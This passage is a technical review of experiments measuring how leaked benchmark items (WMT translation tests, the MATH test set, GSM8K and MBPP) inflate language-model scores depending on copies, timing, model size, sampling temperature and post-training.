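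Calibrating the simpler correction takes only about 10 leaked items, which need not come from the same benchmark. When Wei, Li and colleagues calibrated a version of it on Wikipedia passages, the MMLU error at 64 or 256 copies fell from 13.1 to 5.5 points, compared with 4.7 when they calibrated it on MMLU itself. At 16 copies, however, the Wikipedia calibration raised the error from 6.4 to 6.9 points. Estimating *c* takes several hundred items and a second model, which may also have been trained on the benchmark.

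The simulation favours the method in some respects. It uses the clean twin's answers for every item that did not leak, which removes the variation between two training runs. All the leaked items are exact copies, so the results may not carry over to paraphrases or near-duplicates. The method also requires the developer's cooperation during training, because nobody can add the known leaks to a finished model.

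## Translation tests leaked early, late or throughout training

Most tests in the earlier experiments ask the model to choose among given answers. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, studied translation, where the model writes the answer itself. They leaked translation tests into the pretraining data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and varied which side of the translation they leaked, how often and when.

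### What a BLEU point measures

They scored the translations with BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) introduced in *Bleu*. BLEU measures what proportion of a translation's single words, and of its two-, three- and four-word sequences, also occur in a human reference translation. It combines these proportions into a score from 0 to 100 and penalizes translations that are too short.

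BLEU measures how closely a translation's wording matches a reference translation, so a BLEU point doesn't correspond to one more correct answer in a hundred, as a point of accuracy does. A good translation can score low if its wording differs from the reference, and a leak can raise BLEU just by teaching the model the reference's wording. Typical scores also differ between languages. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) compared BLEU with human judgements of 6,530 pairs of translation systems. When two systems differed by about 1.4 BLEU points, human judges preferred the higher-scoring one 70% of the time. At 2.3 points, they did so 80% of the time.

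### Branching off from a clean run

The training corpus had 325 billion tokens: 60% English text, 35% text in eight other languages and 5% existing translations. The main test items came from the 2023 round of WMT, a yearly translation competition. They cover translation in both directions between English and German, Russian, Ukrainian and Hebrew, as well as English to Czech and Czech to Ukrainian. The procedure was as follows:

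1. Search the training text for the test items, and drop any item if a single match covers more than 70% of its source sentence or its translation. This left 9,491 items.
2. Train a clean model of each size on the whole corpus, and save intermediate versions.
3. Continue training from one of these versions on the same text in the same order, but replace a small part of it with 1, 10 or 100 copies of each test item.
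4. Compare the final BLEU score with the clean model's.

Branching this way saved more than half of the computation. It also made the contaminated and clean models unusually closely matched, because they are identical up to the leak. However, each model size had only one starting point and one order of the data, and scores on single language pairs fluctuated during training, so Kocyigit and colleagues relied on averages and general trends.

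Three kinds of leak, three numbers of copies and four schedules make 36 combinations. A few further formats bring the total for each model size to 42 according to the paper's introduction, or 46 according to its conclusion. Leaked items were a small share of the training corpus in all of them. Assuming about 100 tokens per item, 100 copies of the WMT items make up 0.03% of the corpus.

### Leaking one side or both

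In the full leak, the model saw each source sentence with its translation, in the same format as the later test. In the one-sided leaks, it saw only the source sentences or only the translations, as bare text. The table gives the average gain over the clean model, in BLEU points, when the leak came 90% of the way through training. The averages are calculated from the published scores for the ten WMT language pairs.

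| Model and leaked text | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, source only | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| 1B, translation only | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 1B, both | 1.1 | 3.7 | 5.8 |
| 8B, source only | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| 8B, translation only | −0.1 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 8B, both | 2.3 | 8.7 | 16.0 |

Leaking the source sentences alone did not raise the score. With 100 copies of the translations alone, the 8B model improved on all ten language pairs, but the gain was less than a tenth of that from leaking both together. This is probably because training on a translation alone makes its wording more likely without connecting it to a source sentence. Kocyigit and colleagues conclude that extra copies make little difference when only one side is leaked, which may be slightly too strong for the translations.

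Test sets on the web often keep the sources and the translations in separate files. To imitate this, the researchers inserted the sources and translations as separate documents, either in the same training batch or in different ones. Both versions raised scores more than the translations alone and less than the full leak, and the effect was larger when the documents were in the same batch. The researchers tested this only with a single copy late in training, when even the full leak added about 2 points to the 8B model's score, so the exact ranking of the formats is uncertain.

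In *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that memorized translations can raise scores even for language pairs that never leaked. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on translations between English and ten other languages from FLORES, a test with the same sentences in many languages, until the model had memorized many of them. BLEU scores also rose, by up to 16 points, in most directions between two of those ten languages, which the fine-tuning had not included.

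Tan and colleagues attribute this to memorization of the translations. Leaking translations alone has a weak effect, but their model had seen each translation paired with a source sentence of the same meaning in another language. It had also trained on the items far more intensively than a model does when they appear in a long pretraining run. Leaking one language pair can therefore affect others, provided the model has learned to produce the leaked text as a translation.

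### Memorized wording and better translation

The leaked items are also good training material, so part of the gain could come from the model getting better at translation in general. Kocyigit and colleagues checked this with the 2024 round of WMT, which they had not leaked. The next table shows results for the full leak at 90% of training. It compares the average gains on the four language pairs with published scores for both years: English to German, Russian and Ukrainian, and Czech to Ukrainian.

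| Copies | 1B, leaked test | 1B, new test | 8B, leaked test | 8B, new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 8.8 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 6.3 | 1.8 | 16.0 | 2.7 |

With 100 copies, most of the gain was specific to the leaked items. With one copy, the 1B model gained as much on the new test as on the leaked one, and the 8B model's gain on the new test was about two thirds of its gain on the leaked one. Kocyigit and colleagues write that larger models are more sensitive to even one copy. This is true of the total gain, but the part specific to the leaked items was only about 0.8 points in the 8B model, and four language pairs from one run are too few to distinguish that from noise.

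The leak raised scores on the new test, whereas in Hubble leaked items hardly helped with unseen ones. Some of the gain may come from practice with the test's format, since the leaked items had the same format as the evaluation. Leaking the sources alone, without that format, brought almost no gain on the new test.

### Copies and model size

Across all schedules, the largest final gain was about 9 BLEU points in the 1B model and 30 in the 8B model. On average, the full leak raised the 8B model's scores 2.5 times as much as the 1B model's. Among the leaks at 90% of training, the largest gain on the ten language pairs was 22 points, for English to Czech, so the 30-point gain must come from a different schedule.

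In the 8B model, going from 1 to 10 copies added about 6 points on average, and going from 10 to 100 added about 7 more. The gains had not levelled off at 100 copies, unlike those on the multiple-choice tests of Bordt and colleagues, where most models were close to the maximum score at 144 copies.

Kocyigit and colleagues report that for some language pairs the gain rose and then fell as the number of copies increased, as in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. But this was not the usual pattern. When the full leak came at 90% of training, scores were higher with 10 copies than with 1, and higher still with 100, for all ten language pairs in both models.

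A ceiling on scores cannot explain the 8B model's larger gain, because the 1B model started lower, at an average of 17.7 BLEU compared with 25.8 for the 8B model, and had more room to improve. The two models also trained on the same text with the same settings, which rules out differences in exposure share and learning rate.

As in Hubble, however, the smaller model trained for longer relative to its size. The corpus is about 16 times the Chinchilla-optimal number of tokens for the 1B model and about 2 times for the 8B model. After a leak at the 90% mark, 33 billion tokens remain, which is 1.6 times the optimal number for the 1B model and 0.2 times for the 8B model. The 8B model gained more from the same exposure, but this may be partly because the 1B model had more opportunity to forget.

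### Languages with little or no training text

Kocyigit and colleagues also leaked 2,136 FLORES items in Achinese, Wolof and Yoruba, three languages they had excluded from the corpus. Even 100 copies had almost no effect on the 8B model's translation into English. The final score rose from 0.1 to 0.7 for Achinese and from 1.5 to 1.8 for Wolof, and fell slightly for Yoruba. Immediately after the leak, the scores had risen by at most 3 points.

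They conclude that a leak has a measurable effect only if the model has some ability in the language. The model was good at English, so it could have produced the leaked translations, but it probably didn't recognize the source sentences well enough to connect them with those translations.

Above that threshold, more text in a language did not mean a larger gain. The corpus contained 56 billion tokens of Russian, 5.7 billion of Czech and 1.4 billion of Hebrew. With 100 late copies of the full items, the 8B model gained 12 points on English to Russian, 22 on English to Czech and 15 on English to Hebrew. The 1B model gained least on Hebrew of the three, which may mean that a smaller model needs more text in a language before a leak has its full effect.

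Gains were usually larger for translation out of English than into it, although the model writes English best. Kocyigit and colleagues link this to the lower starting scores in that direction. The difference is clearest in percentages, which exaggerate gains from a low starting score. For the four languages tested in both directions, 100 copies seen late in training raised BLEU by an average of 15.6 points out of English and 14.5 points into English.

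### Early, late and evenly spread leaks

The researchers inserted the test items at 30%, 60% or 90% of training, or scattered them at random between 30% and 90%. They call these schedules early, middle, late and uniform.

For German to English, 100 copies of the full items at the 30% mark raised the 8B model's score to about 70. Around 100,000 training steps later, it had fallen to about 40. These numbers must be scores, although the paper's wording suggests they are gains, because no final gain exceeded about 30 points. The clean model finished at 33.6, so the early leak's final gain was about 6 points. The late leak caused a smaller spike but a higher final score of 47.6, a gain of 14 points. The uniform leak produced no sharp spike and the highest final score.

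Kocyigit and colleagues report the same general pattern for other language pairs, both model sizes and all three numbers of copies. A leak near the end of training therefore does not necessarily inflate the score more than one spread over a longer period.

They suggest that early leaks cause larger spikes because the learning rate is higher at that point. It followed a cosine curve after a short warm-up. If it fell to zero by the end, its value at a fraction *p* of the run was approximately:

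learning rate ÷ peak learning rate = ½ × (1 + cos π*p*)

They do not give the final learning rate, so the next table gives a range, assuming the rate ended between zero and a tenth of its peak. For items with 100 copies, the table also gives an estimate of how much text followed the last copy.

| Schedule | Text after the last copy (billion tokens) | Learning rate at exposure (% of peak) |
|---|---|---|
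| Early | 228 | 79–81 |
| Middle | 130 | 35–41 |
| Late | 33 | 2–12 |
| Uniform | 34 | 37–43 on average |

The late leak had far less time to fade than the early leak, which more than made up for its lower learning rate. The time since the last copy was almost the same for the late and uniform leaks, because the last of 100 scattered copies usually falls just before the 90% mark. But the late leak's learning rate was about 4 to 15 times lower than the uniform leak's average.

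The learning rate can explain why the uniform leak had an advantage even with a single copy. Spacing could also have favoured the uniform leak, as Bordt and colleagues suggested for their multiple-choice questions, but only when there was more than one copy. Recency cannot explain the single-copy advantage either, because a single copy in the uniform schedule was followed by 130 billion tokens on average, four times as many as in the late schedule.

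Another possible cause is gradient clipping, which limits how far an unusually large gradient can move the parameters. Kocyigit and colleagues mention it as a reason why the uniform leak also produced the largest gains on the new test. Test items that arrive together could trigger this limit more often than scattered ones, and each copy would then have less effect.

On the new test, late leaks brought larger gains than early ones, which the learning rate alone does not explain. With 100 copies, the 8B model's average gain on the four pairs was 2.7 points after the late leak and 1.5 after the middle one. Kocyigit and colleagues suggest that a model that has trained for longer generalizes better from good examples, even at a lower learning rate. The model also had less time to forget the late leak, which could have contributed to the larger final gain, but they found that the immediate jump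 on the new test was also highest after the late leak.

The result on late leaks therefore applies to runs whose learning rate has fallen steeply. Repeating the four schedules at a constant rate would show whether a late leak is stronger without that fall, as Magar and Schwartz's experiment with BERT suggests. It would also help explain why the Hubble model retained items from the last quarter of training better than items spread over the whole run. Hubble's last-quarter leak continued to the end of training, whereas the late translation leak was followed by another 33 billion tokens of training, during which its effect could fade.

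Kocyigit and colleagues consider the uniform leak the most realistic, because developers usually shuffle their training data. They also question whether experiments that add test items to an already trained model exaggerate the effect of a leak. Their comparison suggests that such experiments need not exaggerate it if the learning rate is low and enough clean text follows. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (Kocyigit and Yildirim, 2026) cites this comparison to support using that design.

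## Copies of the MATH test set and answers the model must write out

In the translation experiments, the model had to reproduce fairly short texts. A solution to a MATH competition problem can run to almost 2,000 tokens, and it counts only if the final result is correct. Schaeffer and colleagues leaked the whole MATH test set into the training data to find out how many copies a model needs before its score rises. They also tested how the effect changes with model size, training length and the way the model chooses its tokens.

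### Copying the whole test set

The models have 34, 62, 93, 153 or 344 million parameters. They use the architecture of Qwen3 but started from random parameters, and in the main experiment each trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The procedure was as follows:

1. Write out each of the 5,000 problems with its full solution, in the template that the evaluation program uses.
2. Make 0, 1, 3, 10, 32, 100, 316, 1,000 or 3,162 copies of this text, which is about 1.4 million tokens long.
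3. Fill the rest of the model's token budget with web text from FineWeb-Edu, and shuffle everything.
4. Train one model on the mixture, have it solve the 5,000 problems, and check its final results.

The token budget is fixed, so every copy replaces some web text. The next table gives the exposure share for each combination, calculated from the token counts. A dash means the copies alone would exceed the budget.

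| Copies | 34M | 62M | 93M | 153M | 344M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.08% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 2% | 1% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 21% | 11% | 8% | 5% | 2% |
| 316 | 65% | 36% | 24% | 14% | 6% |
| 1,000 | – | – | 75% | 46% | 20% |
| 3,162 | – | – | – | – | 64% |

Only the largest model can have trained on 3,162 copies, and the two smallest cannot have trained on even 1,000, so all five sizes can be compared only up to 316 copies. The test set's shares of the training data are also very high for an accidental leak. All the text that Wei and colleagues inserted into the shorter Hubble runs, including books and biographies, made up 0.08% of the training data, about the same share as one copy of MATH for the 93-million-parameter model.

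Schaeffer and colleagues also had to fix the scoring. A widely used evaluation program from the research group EleutherAI gave MATH's own reference solutions a score of only about 70%. The program removed the marker around each final answer before sending the answer to a parser that needed it, so the parser failed on expressions such as the fraction 9/7. A model that recited every solution perfectly would also have scored about 70%, and the error would have hidden almost a third of the inflation in its score. The developers fixed the program in August 2025, but MATH scores that other researchers published before then may be too low.

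### A jump near 100 copies

With up to 10 copies of the test set in the training data, the models scored about the same as models trained on none. Near 100 copies, the score rose sharply, and at 316 it was almost perfect. These results are for models that always chose the most likely next token.

Multiple-choice scores rise with far fewer copies. Bordt and colleagues trained a 350-million-parameter model, also on 20 tokens per parameter of FineWeb-Edu, and its multiple-choice score rose 25 points with 12 copies. The 344-million-parameter model here gained hardly anything on MATH from 10. The two experiments differ in other ways, such as the learning rate, but the most obvious reason for the gap is that MATH requires the model to write out a whole solution.

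It can also explain why the score rises so suddenly. Suppose the model's most likely token is correct 95% of the time, independently at each position. It then completes a 200-token solution without an error in about 0.004% of cases. If each token is correct 99.9% of the time, it does so in about 82% of cases. The model can therefore memorize individual tokens steadily better while its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. The loss, which averages over tokens, would show the improvement much earlier.

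Larger models gained more from the same number of copies. Schaeffer and colleagues measured the factor by which the leak lowered the loss, which grew with model size even though the largest model's exposure share was a tenth of the smallest model's. However, some of the difference between the sizes could come from the number of updates. By the paper's rule for batch size, the smallest model trained for fewer than 1,000 steps, with the learning rate still rising for the first 250, while the largest trained for about 5,400.

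### Memorized solutions or learned mathematics

The paper's abstract attributes the gains on leaked problems to "superficial memorization, not generalization", rather than to any mathematics the model might have learned from training 100 times on 5,000 worked solutions.

Altered versions of the leaked problems could test whether a model is reciting memorized solutions. Changing the numbers usually changes the answer, so a model that recites the old solution would get the new problem wrong even if it recognized it. Rewording a problem keeps the answer the same, so a model that solved the original but failed the reworded version would be relying on the exact wording.

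How far a score falls on altered problems also depends on how well the model would do without the leaked test data. These models would solve almost no MATH problems without it, so their scores could fall almost to zero. The score of a large model with real mathematical ability would fall only to its uninflated level, so the drop would be an estimate of how much the leak had raised it.

### The loss after a single copy

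The paper's most striking claim concerns a single copy, which hardly affects the score but lowers the loss. To judge how much a copy is worth, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a scaling law, a formula that relates the loss to the amount of computation used in training. For each number of copies *R* up to 316, they fitted:

loss = E(R) + K(R) ÷ C^α(R)

Here *C* is the training computation, which they estimate as 6 × parameters × training tokens. The second term shrinks as the computation grows, at a speed set by α. *E*, which they call the irreducible error, is what remains when the computation is unlimited. They estimate it at 3.594 for the clean corpus and 0.0347 for 316 copies.

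Almost every model trained on one or more copies had a measured loss below 3.594. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a contaminated corpus can be worth more than an infinite amount of computation spent on a clean one. (At one point the paper gives the clean value as 0.359. That is probably a misplaced decimal point, because a small model trained on one copy could hardly have reached such a low loss.)

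The contaminated losses in this comparison are measurements, but 3.594 is an extrapolation to infinite computation. Each curve has three adjustable parameters and is fitted to five model sizes, which span a factor of about 100 in computation. The paper reports a close fit within that range, but this does not show that the curve levels off where the formula puts it.

There is good reason to doubt that 3.594 is the true irreducible loss. At that loss, the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 2.7% on average (e^−3.594, a geometric mean). If the loss were irreducible, no model of any size, trained on any amount of educational web text, could predict the solutions to school competition problems better than that. The clean models were more likely too small to show how the loss would continue to fall. The paper also describes the losses at up to 10 copies as close to those of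 clean models. If those losses were below 3.594, the clean models must already have been only slightly above their supposed limit.

The limits for the contaminated corpora are even harder to interpret. The number of copies stays fixed along each curve while the training text grows, so the exposure share falls tenfold from the smallest model to the largest and would reach zero with unlimited computation. *E*(1) is therefore the predicted loss of an infinitely large model that saw the test set once in an infinite amount of text. The experiment doesn't test whether that one copy would still affect the loss.

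Even the drop in loss measured after one copy may come from learning how competition solutions are usually written rather than from memorizing the leaked problems. One copy adds 1.4 million tokens of competition mathematics, all in the template of the later test, to a corpus of general web text. Learning from them how such solutions are written would lower the model's loss on any problem of this kind. Schaeffer and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment supports this explanation, because training clean models on MATH's separate training problems also lowered their loss on the test set. The entire test set was leaked, so there were no held-out test problems for comparison, but measuring the one-copy models' loss on the training problems, which had not leaked, would separate the two effects.

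Schaeffer and colleagues note that their result may contradict two earlier studies. According to one, verbatim memorization after a single exposure is an illusion. In the other, tests of whether a pretrained model had seen a given text reached an AUC of only about 0.69. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that MATH may differ from web text in a way that makes its presence in the training data easier to detect. But the more MATH differs from the rest of the corpus, the more a single copy can teach the model about the genre, so less of the drop in loss is evidence that the model remembers particular solutions.

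### Longer training and the crossover

To test whether more training text weakens the effect of the leaked test set, Schaeffer and colleagues also trained models on 2, 4, 8 and 16 times the compute-optimal amount of text, always using new web text. Longer training lowered the loss on MATH when the data contained few copies of the test set but raised it when there were many. The change from falling to rising loss came at 32 copies in the 34-million-parameter model, at 10 in the next larger one and at a single copy in the 93-million-parameter model.

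In their interpretation, new text improves the model in general but also dilutes the leaked test data. The optimizer used no weight decay, so the rise in loss cannot come from the gradual shrinking of old updates that Bordt and colleagues calculated. Training on the additional text must either have undone some of the memorization or spaced the copies too far apart to reinforce one another.

Schaeffer and colleagues also conclude that the advantage from contamination disappears more readily in larger models. The crossover is poor evidence for this, because it depends on the size of the initial advantage. Suppose that longer training lowers a clean model's loss from 4.0 to 3.7. Two contaminated models that start at 3.9 and 3.5 and lose their whole advantage will also end at 3.7. The first model's loss falls and the second's rises, so they are on opposite sides of the crossover even though neither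 kept any advantage.

The larger model's crossover may therefore be lower only because each copy of the test set had reduced that model's loss more, as Schaeffer and colleagues found at the compute-optimal length. The larger model may also have gained less from the additional web text. The smallest model's compute-optimal run was so short that it had much to gain from more training.

The larger model's token budget also complicates the comparison. At every training length, the 93-million-parameter model trains on 2.7 times as much text as the 34-million-parameter model, so a fixed number of copies makes up a smaller share of its training data. Going from the compute-optimal amount of text to 16 times that amount adds 28 billion tokens for the larger model and 10 billion for the smaller one. If forgetting depends on the absolute amount of clean text, the larger model would forget more for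 that reason alone.

But the crossover does not come at a fixed share of the training data either. In the compute-optimal runs, it falls from 32 copies in the smallest model, or 6.6% of the training data, to one copy in the 93-million-parameter model, or less than 0.1%. If it came at the same share in every model, it would instead rise to about 88 copies.

To tell which models forget faster, one would subtract the loss of a clean model of the same size and training length, then calculate how much of the original advantage remains. Giving the larger model 2.7 times as many copies would also equalize the shares. The published crossovers come from three model sizes, one training run per setting, and copy counts that roughly triple at each step.

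These results also describe the loss, not the score. Models trained on 10 copies or fewer had hardly any score inflation for overtraining to reduce. For models trained on many copies, the rising loss suggests that overtraining reduces inflation, in line with the multiple-choice results. Schaeffer and colleagues note, however, that developers often repeat selected documents tens or hundreds of times, or train on the whole corpus four times or more. In this study, the additional text was always new, which probably made the dilution stronger than it would be in such runs.

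### Why long answers are hard to recite

MATH solutions range from 15 to 1,949 tokens, and scores were lower for longer solutions. *Causally Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Benchmarks*, a 2025 workshop paper by the same group, reports that longer solutions need more copies to reach the same score.

Schaeffer and colleagues explain this with the kind of calculation used to find the chance that a machine runs for a given number of hours without failing. At each token there is some risk that the model departs from the memorized text, and it reproduces the solution only if it never does. These risks accumulate, so longer solutions are harder to reproduce. But as the model writes, it also has more of the solution to go on, which usually makes the next token easier to predict.

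For most models, they found that the average loss at token *t* of a solution followed this formula, with the preceding tokens all correct:

lossₜ ≈ F + A ÷ t^β

*F* is a floor that the loss approaches late in the solution, *A* is the size of the part that declines, and β is how fast it declines. (The paper uses *E* and α here too, but they are not the same quantities as in the scaling law.) The probability of a correct token is roughly e to the power of minus the loss. Multiplying the probabilities for all *T* tokens means adding up the losses, and replacing the sum with an integral gives the probability of a complete recitation:

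P(T) ≈ exp[ −F(T − 1) − A(T^(1−β) − 1) ÷ (1 − β) ]

Three cases follow. The next table illustrates them with invented values and *A* = 0.1 throughout.

| Case | F | β | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponentially fast decoherence | 0.05 | 1.5 | 0.6% | practically 0% |
| Brittle memorization | 0 | 0.5 | 17% | 0.2% |
| Deterministic lock-in | 0 | 1.5 | 84% | 82% |

In a model with little or no contamination, the risk of error at each token never falls below a fixed level above zero, so the chance of completing a solution shrinks exponentially with its length. At intermediate contamination, that minimum risk is practically zero, but the risk declines too slowly to keep the chance of completing a solution from shrinking towards zero as solutions get longer. The model can still recite short solutions.

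At high contamination, β exceeds 1, and the risk falls so quickly that the sum of all future risks is finite. A model that gets through the opening of the solution will therefore almost certainly finish it, and the chance of a complete recitation levels off at exp(−A ÷ (β − 1)), which is 82% in the example.

*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, the earlier version of the paper, described scores as falling exponentially with length at the highest contamination and more slowly at low contamination. The later version reverses this, with the exponential decline at low contamination, and only the later account agrees with the formula.

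The formula fits worst for the 344-million-parameter model trained on 3,162 copies, where lock-in should be strongest. The loss is around 0.001 for most of the solution but rises sharply towards the end. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the rise to the changing mix of problems. All 5,000 solutions contribute to the loss at the first token, but only the 100 longest reach token 800, and these are harder to memorize throughout. This explanation is reasonable, but it also means that one curve cannot describe both short and long solutions, and that the prediction for very long solutions rests on few examples.

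The formula also gives the chance of reproducing the reference solution exactly, but the score depends only on the final answer. A model that writes "so" instead of "thus" has departed from the memorized text, yet it may well return to it and reach the right answer. The real score can therefore be higher than the formula predicts.

### Sampling temperature

An evaluator can have the model choose the most likely token every time or draw tokens at random according to their probabilities. The temperature, τ, controls how random the draw is. The model computes a number, called a logit, for each possible token, and the program divides the logits by τ before turning them into probabilities. A temperature of 0 means always taking the most likely token, 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and higher values make unlikely tokens more likely.

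Temperature strongly affects whether a model can recite a long solution, because small changes in the probability of each token compound. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 99% at every step and a single wrong token the remaining 1%, it always completes a 200-token solution at a temperature of 0. It succeeds 98% of the time at 0.5, 13% at 1, and about once in 10,000 attempts at 1.5.

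The measured scores followed a similar pattern, hardly changing up to a temperature of about 0.56 and then falling quickly. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models trained on up to 10 copies, but cut those of models trained on 1,000 copies by a factor of up to 40. Accuracy fell more on longer solutions. In the largest model trained on 316 copies, the same increase reduced accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

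The survival formula suggests why. In a memorized solution, the gap between the logit of the correct token and those of its rivals grows roughly as β × ln *t*. Sampling at temperature τ divides this gap by τ, so the risk declines as if β were β ÷ τ. A model with β = 0.8 belongs to the brittle case at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 its effective β is 1.6, and it behaves as if it had locked in. An evaluator may therefore measure much more inflation at temperature 0 than at 1 in the same model.

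Schaeffer and colleagues call high temperature a "truth serum" that separates memorization from reasoning, and they propose testing models at a range of temperatures to detect contamination. Their experiment cannot show that this test works, because it includes no model that can solve MATH problems without having trained on them. The clean models scored near zero at every temperature, so their scores could barely fall. A competent model also has to write a long chain of correct steps, and enough randomness will cause errors in those steps too. Validating the test would require comparing a contaminated model with a clean one that has a similar score at temperature 0.

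### Capacity and incentive

Leaked test data can evidently bring a model close to a perfect score, yet Bordt and colleagues found that sufficiently long training removes the effect of even 144 copies. In *The Contamination Paradox*, Schaeffer, Liu and colleagues (2025) try to reconcile the two findings. They propose that memorization of a test set depends on the model's capacity (its number of parameters) and its incentive (the relative reduction in training loss from memorizing the test set). They also relate the score to the exposure share, or "dose", for models of different sizes.

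The incentive is easy to estimate. Training lowers the average loss over all tokens, so memorizing the leaked ones lowers it by:

saving = exposure share × (loss on the leaked text before memorizing − loss after)

In the compute-optimal 344-million-parameter model, 100 copies of MATH make up 2% of the training text. If memorizing the test set lowers the loss on it from 3.6 to nearly zero, the average training loss falls by about 0.07. With 16 times as much training text, the same copies would lower the average by less than 0.005. The leaked text would also contribute a smaller part of each parameter update relative to other text.

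Zhang and Stadie interpret the Hubble results similarly. They think the 8B model responded more strongly to a few copies in the shorter run because the copies were less diluted, and that the 1B model needed many copies because it has less capacity. Both results fit *The Contamination Paradox*, but forgetting could also explain them, because the longer run left more clean text after the last copy and the 1B model trained on far more tokens per parameter.

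Other experiments show that model size and the leaked text's share of the training data are not enough to predict score inflation. Bordt and colleagues put 4 copies of some questions and 144 copies of others into the same training run. The model and the total share of leaked text were the same for both groups, yet inflation differed widely. The account can still explain this if share is measured for each item separately, since an item with more copies has a larger share. But Magar and Schwartz kept the ratio of leaked text to Wikipedia text constant while increasing both, and memorization in BERT still rose. A direct test on MATH would compare 10 copies of all 5,000 problems with 100 copies of 500 problems. Both make up about the same share of the training data, but the second repeats each leaked problem ten times as often.

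Timing is the greater difficulty. The Hubble models trained on the test items in the first or last quarter of training had the same size, number of copies and exposure share. Memorizing the items would have reduced each model's training loss over the whole run by about the same amount. Only the model trained on them in the last quarter still had them memorized at the end.

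## Leaks before and during post-training

Magar and Schwartz fine-tuned BERT before testing it, but later researchers mostly tested models straight after pretraining. Developers usually apply supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning before releasing a model. Post-training on data without test items could strengthen or weaken the effect of an earlier leak, and post-training data can also contain test items.

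### Clean post-training after a leak has faded

Kocyigit and Yildirim tested whether post-training brings back an effect that further pretraining has removed. They leaked GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, and MBPP, a set of short programming tasks in Python. Their starting points were four released models without post-training: Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and Google's Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion. The procedure was as follows:

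1. Continue pretraining each model on 25 billion tokens of web text, code and worked mathematics.
2. Repeat the run with five copies of both test sets at random positions in the first 2 billion tokens.
3. Fine-tune the clean and the contaminated model on the benchmark's separate training problems.
4. In a separate experiment, train the same two models on those problems with reinforcement learning.
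5. Compare the contaminated model with the clean one after each stage.

If each item is about 200 tokens long, the leaked test data made up less than 0.01% of the text. The models are clean only relative to this leak, because Alibaba and Google may already have trained them on some test items. Any such exposure affects both versions of a model equally.

For reinforcement learning, Kocyigit and Yildirim used group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to each question, here 16, and a program gives each answer a reward. Training then makes an answer more or less likely depending on how its reward compares with the others:

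advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training never shows the model a written solution. In this study, a correct maths answer got 2 points, and answers in the required format got more.

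The leak made the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's scores jump, especially on MBPP, but the gain faded as training continued. By the end of the 25 billion tokens, none of the contaminated models had a consistent advantage over its uncontaminated counterpart. After the leak, the 4-billion-parameter model was trained on only about 0.3 times the compute-optimal amount of clean text, compared with 2.3 times for the smallest model. The learning rate was low throughout, so the leak may have had a fairly weak effect to begin with.

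The gap reappeared after post-training. On GSM8K, the contaminated models scored more than 2 points above the clean ones after both fine-tuning and GRPO, except for the smallest Qwen model after fine-tuning. That model had the largest gap, 4 points, after GRPO. In the other three, the gap was wider after fine-tuning than after GRPO. On MBPP, the gaps also exceeded 2 points, but Kocyigit and Yildirim report only the larger models because the smaller ones gave noisy results.

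They conclude that continued pretraining hides the leaked information without erasing it. The leak may still have made the right answers slightly more probable, but not enough to change what the model wrote. Fine-tuning on similar problems helps a model work through a problem to a final answer, and the small remaining advantage could then be enough for the model to solve some of those problems.

### Gains on tests that did not leak

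To check whether the contaminated models had also become better at maths and programming in general, Kocyigit and Yildirim tested them on GSMPlus, a set of altered GSM8K problems, and on HumanEval, another set of Python tasks. After fine-tuning, the contaminated models' advantage grew only on the leaked tests. After GRPO, it grew on the other tests too, though by less. Kocyigit and Yildirim suggest that GRPO turns some of what the model learned from the leak into more general ability.

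The evidence for this is weak. GSMPlus problems are altered versions of GSM8K problems, so a model that remembers the originals may score higher on them without being better at maths in general. HumanEval has only 164 problems, too few to detect a difference of a few points.

The prompts also differed between the two methods. The leaked items and the fine-tuning data used the same prompt as the later evaluation, so the clean models could catch up through exposure to it during fine-tuning. The GRPO runs used a different prompt, so the contaminated models could have kept an advantage on every test from their earlier training with the evaluation prompt. Kocyigit and Yildirim suspect that the prompt contributed. But familiarity with it should also have helped the contaminated models before post-training, when there was no consistent gap between them and the clean models.

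To study the effect of size, they subtracted the contaminated model's advantage on GSMPlus from its advantage on GSM8K, the leaked test. This leaves the part of the gain specific to GSM8K. After fine-tuning, this difference was larger in the bigger models. After GRPO, it was smaller in the bigger models and sometimes negative, meaning that the advantage was greater on GSMPlus than on GSM8K.

The comparison covers just two sizes from each family, and each difference combines the errors of four scores. The difference also grew with size before any post-training, when there was no consistent inflation. Fine-tuning may therefore not have caused the trend seen after it.

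### How certain the reopened gap is

The gaps are small for tests of this length. If *p* is a model's accuracy and *n* the number of test items, Kocyigit and Yildirim calculate the 95% interval for the gap as:

gap ± 1.96 × √(SE²contaminated + SE²clean), where SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

If both models answer about half the problems correctly, the interval extends 3.8 points in either direction for GSM8K, which has 1,319 test problems, and 6.2 points for MBPP, which has 500. Taken individually, most gaps of 2 to 4 points are therefore compatible with no effect.

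The formula treats the two scores as independent, although both models answer the same questions. Comparing the models problem by problem would probably narrow the intervals. But the formula leaves out random variation between training runs, and including it would widen them. In Hubble, for example, twin models differed by 5 points on a test that had not leaked.

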